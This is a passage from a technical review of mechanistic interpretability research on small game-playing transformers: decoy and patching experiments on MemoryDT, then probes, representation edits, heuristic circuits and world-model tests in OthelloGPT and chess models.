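Single decoys had less predictable effects. If the effects of the two decoys simply added up, each should have achieved about half of the full change. This happened in roughly half the cases, but in others a single decoy did almost nothing. The two squares should also have been interchangeable, but in one case, with a ball as the instruction and a target return of 0, a key at (0,5) achieved 0.43 of the effect of both decoys together and a key at (4,2) only 0.03. A threshold in later layers could explain why a single decoy sometimes has little effect, but not, by itself, why the two squares differ so much.

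Bloom and Bailey also changed the token's projection on the instruction direction without adding any objects. They plotted the logit difference against the projection, and the curves closely resembled those from the decoys. They concluded that the instruction direction entirely explains why the decoys work. The similar curves support this conclusion, but a stricter test would add the decoys while holding the projection fixed, to see whether any effect remains. They also did not test a decoy at a square where the feature map predicts no effect, which would have shown how much any unfamiliar object disturbs the model.

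The same decoys worked on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same data. Used together, the two decoys came closer to the effect of a true change of instruction than they had in the first model, and sometimes exceeded it. The differences between single decoys were similar in both models. The weakness is therefore not an accident of one training run, though Bloom and Bailey note that the models are so similar that the transfer is unsurprising.

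Adding up evidence is sensible in normal play, where only one instruction exists. To resist the decoys, the network would have to check that the objects form a possible scene, which would probably take a more complicated circuit. MemoryDT's simple sum made the feature easy to find, but it also let the decoys fool the model. Bloom and Bailey therefore question whether interpretable networks are also more robust against adversarial inputs.

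All of these edits change the observation token before any attention head or MLP has processed it. They show that the network gets the instruction from a particular direction in its input, and that this direction affects a choice four steps later. They don't show how the layers store the instruction in the meantime.

### From the instruction to the turn

MemoryDT does not fully implement the exclusive-or. Reversing the instruction direction often reversed the preferred turn, but not with a target of 0.892 when the key was on the left and the ball on the right. Bloom and Bailey leave the cause open, but the look-back behaviour is a likely one. In this arrangement, a ball instruction requires a right turn, and after a key instruction the model also turns right to begin its look back. The first turn can therefore be the same for both instructions even though the model goes on to different objects.

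Bloom had already applied activation patching to this case in the earlier post. In the clean run, with a key as the instruction, the logit difference between left and right was −0.066, so the two turns were almost equally likely. In the corrupt run, with a ball as the instruction, the difference was −8.275, which strongly favors right. He then restored activations from the clean run one at a time. Information about the instruction moved directly from the first observation, the only one that shows the instruction, to the observation from which the model predicts its turn, without being relayed through the timesteps in between.

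Bloom gives the target return in this experiment as 0 and calls the right turn a failure. This does not match the behaviour he describes elsewhere. When the instruction is a ball and the ball is on the right, turning right is the successful choice, and the model did not clearly favour one action in this arrangement only when the target return was high. The clean run probably had the high target return.

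Bloom found the same experiment with the RTG harder to interpret. The reward arrives only at the end of an episode, so all the RTG tokens before then have the same value. To keep the input similar to those in training, he had to change them all at once, which spread the cause of any effect over many positions. The logit difference went from −0.066 to −5.096. Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 1 recovered 0.87 of the gap, while restoring the output of the next MLP recovered nothing. Bloom found this strange and thought he might have made a mistake.

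The two results can both be true, because information that one MLP writes into the residual stream can reach later attention heads or the output head without passing through the next MLP. Individual patches don't show which route the information takes. Changing the target also altered the attention pattern. In one first-layer head, a target of 0 led action tokens and later RTG tokens to attend to the RTG token at the seventh timestep, while observation tokens still attended to the first observation.

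Bloom and Bailey did not find a complete circuit that combines the instruction with the target arrangement and the RTG. They leave this to future work, along with explaining the cases in which the choice does not reverse. Researchers have since made more progress on memory in DreamerV3, a recurrent agent that carries its memory forward in an internal state instead of looking back at earlier tokens. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025) extracts small subnetworks from the agent that preserve full task performance.

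### Embedding statistics in larger models

In *Toward Explainable Offline RL*, Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025) statistically analyzed the embeddings of an Elastic Decision Transformer in robot locomotion tasks. This model adjusts how much history it uses so that it can combine good parts of mediocre trajectories. They also presented the study at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, as *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers*.

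They added a training term from research on intrinsic motivation, which usually means a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. A small network tries to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, and its error tends to be large on unfamiliar inputs. Since an offline model cannot explore, Guiducci and colleagues added the error to the loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{EDT}} + \lVert f_{\mathrm{pred}}(x) - f_{\mathrm{target}}(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

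In a variant called EDT-SIL, $x$ is the embedding of the state, while in EDT-TIL it is the output of the transformer. On the "medium" D4RL datasets, the better variant scored higher than the ordinary model in all four tasks, by 0.16 points in HalfCheetah to 5 points in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. On the noisier "medium-replay" datasets, the ordinary model was best in Ant. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

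To explain the gains, Guiducci and colleagues recorded the state embeddings while trained models ran and computed their average length, average cosine similarity and covariance trace (the sum of the variances along all dimensions). For each task, they reported the measure that correlated most strongly with the score. The last column below shows the same calculation using the averages they published for the "medium-replay" datasets.

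| Task | Measure | Correlation with score, "medium" | Correlation with score, "medium-replay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Covariance trace | −0.907 | +0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | Covariance trace | +0.850 | +0.25 |
| Hopper | Cosine similarity | +0.658 | +0.97 |
| Walker2d | Cosine similarity | −0.950 | −0.93 |

Each of these correlations rests on only three points, the averages for the ordinary model and the two variants. With three points, two unrelated, normally distributed measures would show a correlation of at least 0.95 in either direction about one time in five, and choosing the strongest of three measures makes a high value still more likely. Guiducci and colleagues interpret the differences between tasks as a sign that each task needs its own kind of representation. But the correlation also changes sign within Ant, where only the data differ, which suggests that chance may explain some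 of these differences.

Guiducci and colleagues also describe the variants too generally. They write that EDT-SIL consistently makes embeddings more compact, but on the "medium" HalfCheetah data both the covariance trace and the average length rose slightly. They credit EDT-TIL with making embeddings more nearly perpendicular, but cosine similarity fell in only two of the four tasks on each type of dataset.

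The paper reports statistically significant differences in embeddings between the models, some with $p < 0.001$. The reported values are consistent with a test on nine measurements, three for each type of model, and each set of three seems to come from repeated runs of the same trained network. If so, the test shows that these networks differ, but not that retraining them would produce the same differences.

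Even a reliable correlation would not show what caused the higher scores. The added loss could change the embeddings and separately improve the policy. The statistics also only loosely reflect what a network computes. For example, a network can double the length of its embeddings and compensate in its later weights, which quadruples the covariance trace but leaves its actions unchanged. A direct test would be to train the ordinary model with a penalty on cosine similarity alone and check whether its Walker2d score rises.

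## Does a model trained only on lists of moves keep track of the board?

MemoryDT receives a view of its surroundings at every step, whereas OthelloGPT receives only the names of the squares where players have put discs. Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, then flips the enclosed discs. The list of moves doesn't record these flips, so a network that predicts legal moves must either work out whose disc is on each square or find a shortcut.

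### A network trained on random games

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. They trained it on 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random, so there was no strategy to imitate. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The embeddings started out random, and nothing in the input showed which squares were next to each other.

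On new games, the trained model's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. The rate was 5.17 per cent for a second model, trained on a much smaller collection of championship games. These figures count only the most probable move. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that OthelloGPT gives to all illegal moves and found that it stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58.

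Li and colleagues also checked whether the model could be recalling games from its training data. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they trained another model on data leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four. Its error rate on the missing games was only 0.02 per cent, so it could not have relied on memorised games.

### Reading the board from the activations

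The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the model's activation at the latest move, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. On average 47 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that always predicts "empty" has an error rate of 53 per cent.

| Probe | Untrained network, lowest error | Trained on random games, lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

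The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The non-linear probe was far more accurate, but only on the trained network, so its hidden layer could not compute the board from just any encoding of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially non-linear form. In the championship model, the same type of probe had an error rate of at least 9.4 per cent.

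### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed a single square in the activations and left the list of moves as it was. They adjusted the activation $x$ by gradient descent until the probe $p_\theta$ reported the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's answer is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Editing one layer was not enough. In one published example, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably because it could still use unedited activations from earlier moves. Repeating the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last worked best.

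If the altered board allowed $N$ legal moves, the researchers took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal move, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

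In another 1,000 test cases, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such positions never appeared in training, so the network could not have retrieved the right moves from similar games. The later layers apparently work out legal moves at least partly from the state of individual squares.

### Why "black" and "white" were the wrong labels

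*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), corrected the conclusion that the representation is non-linear. A linear probe succeeds if each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both Black and White, and with these labels the rule for a legal move is the same for both.

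Suppose that after 20 moves square E3 holds a black disc, it is Black's turn, and Black's next move does not flip the disc. The disc is still black, but it is now White's turn, so it changes from "mine" to "yours". If the network stores "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1 along some direction, the value for E3 changes from +1 to −1. The table also shows what would happen if the disc were white.

| Disc on E3 | Moves played | Player to move | Relative label | Value along the direction |
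|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 | Black | mine | +1 |
| Black | 21 | White | yours | −1 |
| White | 20 | Black | yours | −1 |
| White | 21 | White | mine | +1 |

A value of +1 or −1 can thus mean either colour. A linear probe can't recover the colour even if the activations also encode whose turn it is. With $t = +1$ for Black's turn and $t = -1$ for White's, the colour is the product of $t$ and the value along the direction, but a linear probe can only add the two numbers. The same exclusive-or problem arose in MemoryDT's choice of which way to turn. The non-linear probes worked because their hidden layer let them convert "mine" and "yours" back into colours.

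The example also explains the linear probe's errors. A square outside the centre is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves, and a linear probe can detect that even in an untrained network. If its predictions of the colour of occupied squares are no better than chance, its overall accuracy should be about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5 per cent, close to what researchers found.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and also found that the relative labels work. The linear results below are theirs. The non-linear results come from Li and colleagues' work on the original model and are converted from error rates.

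| Layer | Linear, black/white | Non-linear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

With the right labels, the simpler probe is more accurate at every layer. Nanda and colleagues report a peak accuracy of 99.6 per cent on the original model. Their baseline of about 35 per cent, from an untrained network, is hard to interpret because a probe could do better by always answering "empty". A more useful comparison is the 61.8 per cent they got by choosing the most common state of each square at each point in the game.

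The discovery also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector per layer, such as the probe's "mine" direction for the chosen square, instead of taking repeated gradient steps. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the older method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73 without the edit. The success of these additions is good evidence that later layers read the board along roughly these directions.

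Another set of directions represents the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting the direction for one of these discs lowered the average number of errors from 1.686 to 0.486. Editing the square's owner directly had a stronger effect, but this result shows that the network represents changes to the board as well as the board itself.

### Which layers and which models use it

Hazineh and colleagues tested whether each layer's representation of the board affects the model's output. They chose two possible next moves, ran the model on the game with the second move, and replaced one layer's representation of the board with the one the first move would have produced. If the model uses that representation, its output should become more like its output after the first move. The replacement worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no effect on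 the prediction, although the probe was most accurate there. The network has probably finished using the board to score moves by then, even though the probe can still read it.

The weak effect late in the game is less clear. Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30 and still reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. They edited many layers, while Hazineh and colleagues edited one, which may explain the difference. They also found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it also has a way to find them without the complete board.

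Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller models. A model with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger models. Editing the internal representation of the board in one-layer models did not change their moves in the expected way. In a model with four layers and one head, the edits worked about as well as in the full-sized model.

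The one-layer result has a simple possible explanation. If the edit comes after the only layer, only the output head is left to process it, and the head can only take weighted sums. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, so the head could hardly work out legality from an edited board. The layer might still use information about the board internally, between its attention heads and its MLP, where this experiment made no edits.

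An edit can also fail because the network holds a second copy of the information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for such a copy after the fifth layer by deleting the directions found by a probe with 99.4 per cent accuracy, then training a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33 per cent accurate, the same as random guessing among three states. This layer therefore seems to contain no second linear copy, although the test cannot rule out a non-linear one or copies at the positions of earlier moves.

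### Chess, with human players

OthelloGPT learned from random play, and early attempts to edit the championship model had poor results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship collection was too small. He trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site. The input is an ordinary game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and every character is a token, so the model must learn to spell moves as well as choose them.

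The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a sample of 100 games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

Linear probes classified each square into one of 13 states: empty, or one of six types of piece on either side. They were right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent for probes on an untrained network. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, which has the same effect as using the labels "mine" and "yours". *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) confirms that in chess models, too, linear probes fail when pieces are labelled White or Black.

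To edit the board, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. He then compared the model's moves with the rules for a board without the piece:

| 16-layer model | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Part of this improvement could come from suppressing moves by the deleted piece. But some of the edited model's moves were legal only on the altered board, such as moving another piece to the vacated square, so the edit affected more than the deleted piece's moves. It also had side effects. After he deleted a pawn on c2, the probe detected the other pawns less clearly.

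Human games, unlike random ones, also reflect differences in skill. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White's Elo rating, a measure of skill based on past results, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Nobody gave the model any ratings, but estimating skill helps to predict the next move because weak players make different moves from strong ones.

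He then subtracted the average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players, and added the difference to the model's activations during play. From the normal starting position, the 16-layer model's win rate against Stockfish rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. When games began with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. Subtracting the vector instead lowered the two rates to 11.9 and 5.9 per cent respectively.

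Karvonen suggests that the random opening looks like weak play, so the model continues with weak moves until the vector corrects its estimate of the players' skill. If so, the vector elicits ability the model already has. It also resembles the target return in a decision transformer, which selects among the kinds of play in the training data, although here the researcher had to find the vector inside the network.

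### Seven other language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello training with GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With 20,000 games, the versions that had not been pretrained on text had error rates between 23.7 and 37.8 per cent. Pretraining on text often made the results worse. On the full championship data, for instance, it raised GPT-2's error rate from 5.6 to 13.6 per cent. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they made errors 2.8 to 6.2 per cent of the time, even when trained on all the random games.

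Yuan and Søgaard compared models' internal representations by learning a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measuring the cosine similarity after mapping. For models trained on random games, the similarity ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 when the method used matched positions. They also found that the square whose embedding was most similar to that of the model's preferred move was often next to it on the board.

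Yuan and Søgaard regard the similarity between models' activations as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but it is less direct. Two models could have similar activations because both track which squares players have used, or how often one move follows another. The models compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made many illegal moves, and the comparison includes no untrained networks. The study shows that many architectures can learn the task and that their representations have much in common. Yuan and Søgaard did not repeat the test in which a researcher changes one square of the internal board and gets the corresponding legal moves.

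### What the separate directions have in common

An ordinary linear probe for Othello learns 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. It treats "mine on C4" and "mine on C5" as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions are built from shared parts. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state. A linear map $M$ turns the activation $h$ into a matrix $B$, and the probe scores each combination as

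$$B = M(h), \qquad \mathrm{score}(s,c) = r_s^\top B f_c.$$

This probe uses the same three state vectors for every square. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, it reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 in the ordinary probe. A general-purpose compression of the ordinary probe to about the same size reached only 85 per cent. The probe can therefore use fewer parameters and remain this accurate because it separates squares from states, not just because the 192 directions are redundant.

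The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the model never saw. About 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours among these vectors are neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54 per cent of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on artificial activations, with a random vector for each combination of square and state, distance explained 24 per cent. So some of the geometry comes from the probe's design and from patterns in Othello positions, but a good part comes from the network.

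Edits based on the new probe worked almost perfectly, even for several squares at once. Edits based on ordinary linear probes worked equally well. Lee and colleagues searched for the best edit strength separately in each test case, which makes both methods look more reliable than they would with a fixed strength. They do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes with separate square and state vectors.

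### How far to trust an edit

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested edits to the internal representations of a 12-layer chess model trained on human games. They scored each edit by the probability the model then gave to legal moves. Edits made with linear probes scored 88 per cent, and those based on sparse autoencoders scored 41 per cent. They also found that the activations depend on the current position, not on the order of the moves that led to it, so the same edit can work at different points in a game.

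Researchers still have to choose the strength of the edit carefully. Davis and colleagues scaled each edit to half the length of the normalised activation. Much weaker edits had little or no effect, and edits at more than ten times that strength made the model produce nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar, in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the best strength also decreases as the game goes on and the input gets longer. An edit may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong strength.

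In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) are more sceptical about whether chess models use the board at all. They trained 24 models on different collections of games, then had a program play legal moves as White against each model to provoke an illegal reply. One version of the program chose the moves that most increased the error of a linear board probe. If a model relied on the board that the probe reads, this version should have caused more illegal replies than random play.

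The probe-based attack often caused fewer illegal moves than random play did. Against a model trained in the usual way on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for random moves. An attack that searched directly for positions where the model gave an illegal move a high probability succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted play no causal role in most of their models.

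However, their probe reads the last layer, where Hazineh and colleagues found that editing OthelloGPT's representation of the board has no effect, although editing it in the middle layers does. The attack is therefore strong evidence that the last layer doesn't use the board, but weak evidence about earlier layers.

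## Does OthelloGPT know the rules, or many rules of thumb?

Editing experiments show that OthelloGPT uses an internal board when it predicts moves, but not how it works out the board from a list of moves or gets from the board to the legal moves. The findings in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the network combines many independent rules of thumb, each of which concerns a few particular squares and is usually but not always right. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains a compact general procedure, like the one a programmer would write to flip discs in all eight directions after every move.

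### Rules about a few squares

Lin and colleagues number OthelloGPT's eight layers from 0 to 7. One neuron in layer 1 is active when the latest move was A4 and B4 and C4 both have discs. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A neuron in layer 0 suppresses the layer 1 neuron if B4 is empty.

Suppose Black has just played A4. White moves next, so black discs are now "yours" and white discs are "mine".

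| B4, C4, D4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | Correct labels | Squares the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | black, black, black | yours, yours, yours | none |
| white, black, white | black, black, white | yours, yours, mine | D4 |
| white, white, empty | white, white, empty | mine, mine, empty | all three |
| empty, white, black | empty, white, black | empty, mine, yours | none, because the rule does not apply |

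In the third case, A4 was legal only because it enclosed white discs in some other direction. The rule checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but ignores their colours, so it shifts the represented state of all three squares in the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues found that when the rule misfires, the network needs more layers to represent B4 and C4 correctly. They also saw the represented state of many squares change back and forth from layer 0 through layer 4, as expected if rules partly cancel each other. However, they trained the probe on layer 6, so some of these changes may come from applying it to layers with a different format.

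Other neurons detect the lines of discs that make a move legal. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99, which means very few false alarms and very few misses. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns.

Removing one of these neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Removing one from the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities, because a model trained on random games does best by giving every legal move the same probability.

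The logit lens shows the scores of legal moves rising gradually from layer to layer and those of illegal moves falling. Among illegal moves, squares next to a disc score higher than other squares. A legal Othello move must be next to a disc, but not every such move is legal, so favoring these squares may be another rule of thumb. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which also helps predict legal moves because a corner cannot be legal in the first few moves.

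### A decision tree for each neuron

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues, automates the search for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to each MLP neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. A path that ends in a high activation can be read as a rule, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine", which describes a legal diagonal move to C0. A neuron with several such paths is active if any of its rules applies.

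In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Neurons with short rules were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network mainly computes which moves are legal. The remaining neurons may follow rules with more than four conditions, or make sense only as a group. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the activations of the well-described neurons with the trees' predictions, but accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation.

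Singh and colleagues ran a finer test of whether each neuron does what its rule describes. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make the square legal. They zeroed the neurons that matched the first pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with control positions containing only the second.

| Effect on the legal move | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
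|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The abstract describes the effect as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than in the control, but with all 60 squares included the ratio is between 2 and 4. It reaches 10 only on the strictest measure, after the researchers leave out the 12 squares around the centre. The neurons clearly contribute to the moves their rules describe. But in about 70 per cent of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways to recognise it. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Jim Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their trees do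 not cover.

### Could a list of rules be an algorithm?

A reader commenting on the post by Lin and colleagues questions the contrast between rules of thumb and an algorithm. When a short program with a few loops runs, it also performs a long series of checks on particular squares. If the checks all ran at the same time, as they do within a layer of a transformer, they could look like many unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

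The evidence is thin, but it suggests that what OthelloGPT learned cannot be described briefly. Lin and colleagues report that the rule for A4 does not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. We would expect it to if the network had learned one general rule and copied it.

Another comment explains why a transformer could hardly update the board one move at a time. If the network finishes computing the board after each move by layer 5, attention can read that board only from layer 6 onwards, too late to help compute the next board in layers 0 to 5. A complete update could take up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has eight layers. It therefore has to work from partial information about earlier positions, and rules that are usually right may be close to the best it can do.

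### Different openings, same board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to the evidence for world models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They argue that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and even have a decodable state, without tracking the state consistently. Their tests examine only the model's outputs.

They describe a game as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a fixed next state for every legal move. Let $q(s)$ be the state that a sequence of moves $s$ leads to, $L^W(q(s))$ the set of continuations that are legal from there, and $L^m(s)$ the set that the model considers possible. The model recovers the automaton if, for every legal sequence,

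$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s)).$$

A neural network gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as possible only if its probability is above a small threshold.

A model that predicts the next legal moves perfectly has achieved recovery, but one that predicts them almost perfectly can be far from it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, ignoring the game so far, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full. Telling two positions apart usually requires looking many moves ahead, until a column is full in one but not in the other.

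Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test takes two move sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and collects the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. If 10 continuations separate two positions and the model gets 6 right, its recall is 0.6. The random Connect-4 player has a recall of 0. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct, so if it draws 8 and 6 are correct, its precision is 0.75.

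The two kinds of evidence diverged widely in transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models' next turn was valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The models often found the shortest route, but they did badly when forced to take detours.

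For Othello, the result depends on the training data. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the findings, the model trained on championship games does not treat identical boards reached through different openings as the same state, so it may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another. If a small fraction of its moves is replaced with other legal moves, most of its games become illegal. The model trained on random games does not have these problems.

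It is hard to tell which difference between the championship and random data matters. There were far fewer championship games, about 140,000, and good players reach far fewer kinds of position. In random play, the board and the player to move determine the probability of every next move, so knowing how a position arose doesn't help predict the next move. In championship play, the opening may also reveal something about the players' style. The objection applies to the championship model, but the main evidence for an internal board comes from random games and is largely unaffected.

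Tests based only on outputs also cannot show why a model accepts an illegal move. Its internal board may be wrong, or the board may be right and the rules it applies to that board may have failed. The second explanation is plausible for some of OthelloGPT's mistakes because it relies on rules of thumb.

In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues raised the concern that a model fine-tuned on a new task may not use a representation of the state, even if it learned one in its original training. For instance, an OthelloGPT fine-tuned to predict who is ahead could ignore its representation of the board and rely on how often certain squares appear in the list of moves. The editing experiments do not show whether this happens, because they test only the model's original task.

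### Two sets of rules in one network

A network that learned two games might build two separate internal boards if each board were tied to one task. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this with variants of Othello. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. In DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear, a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs, and the starting position is different. Iago has the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

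The researchers trained eight-layer models on 20 million random games from each of two rule sets, mixed together. They measured performance with

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel U)},$$

where $P$ is the correct distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the model's, $U$ gives every move the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. All the mixed models scored above 0.98 on both of their games.

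Linear probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in NoMidFlip and DelFlank games nearly as well as probes trained on those games. This worked for DelFlank even though the two sets of probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. In the model that learned Iago, the directions for Othello and Iago had a similarity of about 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the same procedure was applied to random directions. The network seems to have learned the same board structure for both games despite the different names.

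A shared board is a problem when the two games' rules produce different boards. Suppose Black plays A4 with white discs on B4, C4 and D4 and a black disc on E4. Ordinary Othello flips all three white discs, while NoMidFlip flips B4 and D4 and leaves C4 white. If the list of moves fits both games, the best prediction mixes the legal moves of both. If the games are equally likely, and the first has 8 legal moves and the second has 10, a move legal in both should have a probability of ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1/10 = 0.1125, and a move legal only in the first should have ½ × 1/8 = 0.0625.

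Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles such cases. The MLP in layer 4 (counting from 1) writes a signal about the squares where the games disagree, and a single attention head in layer 5 passes it to that layer's MLP. When they steered this circuit on sequences that fit both games, the share of probability on moves specific to ordinary Othello rose from 0.48 to 0.68 in one direction and fell to 0.01 in the other. Steering the next most important head in the layer had no effect. The network thus uses a shared representation for most of the board and a small, separate circuit to resolve the conflict between the games.

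DelFlank gave a different result. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still fit the rules of ordinary Othello after 5 moves, and about 19 after 10. On longer sequences that fit both games, a probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67 per cent accurate in layer 5, while a probe for the ordinary board was about 99 per cent accurate. The network was representing the game as ordinary Othello from early on. Adding a DelFlank direction in layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77.4 per cent, but steering in layer 5 had almost no effect on the predicted moves.

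The shared boards answer part of Vafa and colleagues' objection, because they show that the representation is not tied to one set of rules or to particular tokens. But the DelFlank probe failed on rare sequences, despite its high average accuracy on random DelFlank games. Dropping the DelFlank board on those sequences is a sensible prediction given how rare they are, but it means that the network keeps a state only where training rewarded it. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games and one size of model.

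### Illegal moves in the activations

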